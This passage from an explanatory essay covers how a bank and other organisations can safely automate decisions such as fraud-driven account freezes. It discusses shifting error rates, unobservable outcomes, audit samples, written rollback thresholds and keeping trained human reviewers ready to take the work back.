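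Patients with black or brown skin should still get a second read throughout the three-year evidence period. The system has performed similarly for them so far, but they account for fewer of the cases and skin cancer is rarer among them. Under the 3/n rule, if a system made no errors in 3,000 cases, of which 60 came from one group, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.1% overall and 5% in that group. The term "local confidence" is as vague as HMRC's "assurance".

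### What changes after launch

Suppose the bank passes every test, its models' errors are independent, and fraud then falls from 100 accounts a day to 20. The models still catch 72.9% of frauds with a unanimous vote, which is now 14.6 a day. They still wrongly flag about 1.2 of the 9,980 honest accounts. The share of freezes that are right is

14.6 / (14.6 + 1.2) = 92%.

The share is now below the 98% threshold, though no model has changed. The expected cost of each freeze is now 71 euros, compared with 18 for a review. The share drops below 98% if fraud declines by less than a fifth, to just under about 84 accounts a day. The freezes may cause that decline themselves if criminals move to other banks.

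People also change their behaviour in response to rules. *Thai Police Adjusting Measures to Fight Scam Mule Accounts* (Judd, 2025) reports that criminal networks changed how they laundered money when Thailand widened its freezes of suspected mule accounts in 2025. Honest people adapted as well. *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (Thairath, 2026) reports that the Bank attributed unusually high withdrawals that month to fear of the freezes, and that many merchants took more cash. A model trained on earlier data might treat a sudden cash withdrawal as a sign of fraud, so the rule could make honest customers look more suspicious.

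A clean record applies only to the model versions that produced it, and an update to a data source that all three models share can introduce a new error in all of them on the same day. The bank should update one model at a time, run each new version in shadow mode beside the old one, and measure shared errors again on investigated accounts before the new version may vote. If the data source changes, the bank should run the old and new feeds side by side.

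### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Once the system freezes accounts automatically, the bank can no longer see what would have happened if they had stayed open. If the system misses a fraudulent account, a victim eventually complains. But no money leaves a frozen account, and an honest customer who doesn't appeal looks the same in the records as a criminal who gave up.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate what statisticians call the problem of selective labels. Courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants will return for trial, but when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back.

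*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines the same problem at companies that release or reject software changes based on offline tests. Once a company automates these decisions, it runs live experiments only on the doubtful changes. The tests can then stop predicting what users do without any visible change in the results of those experiments. Schultzberg proposes still running live experiments on a random share of the changes decided automatically. The data may also show that none of the decisions are ready to be automated. When Schultzberg applied an example rule to 183 past changes at the media site Upworthy, the rule sent every one to a live experiment.

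Investigators should audit a random sample of freezes afterwards, including those that nobody has appealed. The bank should also hold out a random 5% of unanimous flags for a reviewer to decide before any freeze, without seeing the votes. That is about four files a day, at a cost of about 67 euros.

In medicine, a held-out group means some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is difficult to do, and it is hard to justify if the prediction could save a life. The bank has an easier choice, because it can hold the customer's outgoing payments while the reviewer reads the file.

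Neither sample finds missed cases. Accounts with exactly two flags are the best place to look for them. If the models' errors are independent, there are about 95 of these accounts a day, and they include 24 of the 27 frauds that the unanimity rule misses. Frauds that all three models miss will appear only in a random sample of unflagged accounts or in victims' complaints.

### Written conditions for going back

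*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning a system to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or its data coverage changes. The bank should set numerical thresholds for these conditions before launch, because managers who have just announced a success will be reluctant to set them later.

| What the bank observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Unanimous flags average below 62 or above 90 a day over a week | Sends every proposed freeze to a reviewer until it finds the cause |
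| At least 6 of the last 100 audited freezes were wrongful | The same |
| A model or data source changes | Runs the new version in shadow mode and measures shared errors again |
| A freeze skipped a required review or left no record | Disconnects the freeze command at once |
| Fewer than four trained reviewers are on duty | Holds payments instead of freezing accounts |

The figure of 62 is the number of unanimous flags the bank would expect at 84 frauds a day, the point at which only 98% of freezes are right. The audit condition catches problems that leave the total unchanged, as the longer search period did at HMRC. If 1.7% of freezes are wrongful, 100 audits would trigger the condition by chance about 1% of the time, compared with about 80% of the time if 8% are wrongful.

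Organisations can scale back automatic action without switching off the whole system. Thai banks kept acting on suspected fraud but began to hold only the disputed sum. They also promised to release innocent customers within four hours to one working day, down from three to seven days, according to Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Britain's welfare department stopped automatically suspending suspicious benefit claims but still flagged them. An official told MPs in January 2024 that the department made the change because of feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. Such feedback arrives only after people have lost income, so it should not be the only trigger for scaling back.

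The robotaxi company Waymo withdrew only its freeway driving. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) covers 3,871 of its driving systems, which might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, then restored it gradually, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for a second time, after several cars entered another construction closure. Few freeway trips encounter a closure, so ordinary trips provide little evidence about how the cars handle one.

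### Who takes the work back?

A condition for returning to human decisions is useless if nobody is available to make them. HMRC had to train new staff in a simplified payroll check after the suspensions had begun. The Next Web reports that Meta laid off thousands of people, including some who had reviewed accounts and appeals, months after giving AI more power over moderation. Skin-cancer services face a harder problem because they are already short of dermatologists, and NICE gives staff shortages as a reason for considering the technology. If DERM had to stop working alone, hospitals would need more dermatologists.

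The bank needs about three reviewers to take back the review of 74 unanimous flags a day. But it is most likely to need them when something has gone wrong. If customers abroad suddenly mislead all three models, there would be 271 files to review, which would take 11 or 12 people. Those people also need to be in practice, and four held-out files a day won't be enough for a team. Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch lose the skill to take over.

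The bank can keep both the numbers and its reviewers' skill by having people review accounts with two flags. About a quarter of these accounts are fraudulent, so they are worth reviewing anyway, and the 95 files a day occupy four people. If the bank disconnects the freeze command, these reviewers can move to the accounts with unanimous flags, and the software can hold payments on the two-flag accounts they leave.

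The bank should rehearse this, for example by turning off automatic freezes for one day each quarter without warning the reviewers, and planting a few test cases to measure their catch rate. With good reviewers, a day of reviewing unanimous flags costs only about 220 euros more than automatic freezing. If the team can't clear the queue or misses most of the test cases, the bank should limit the software to payment holds until it has hired and trained more people.
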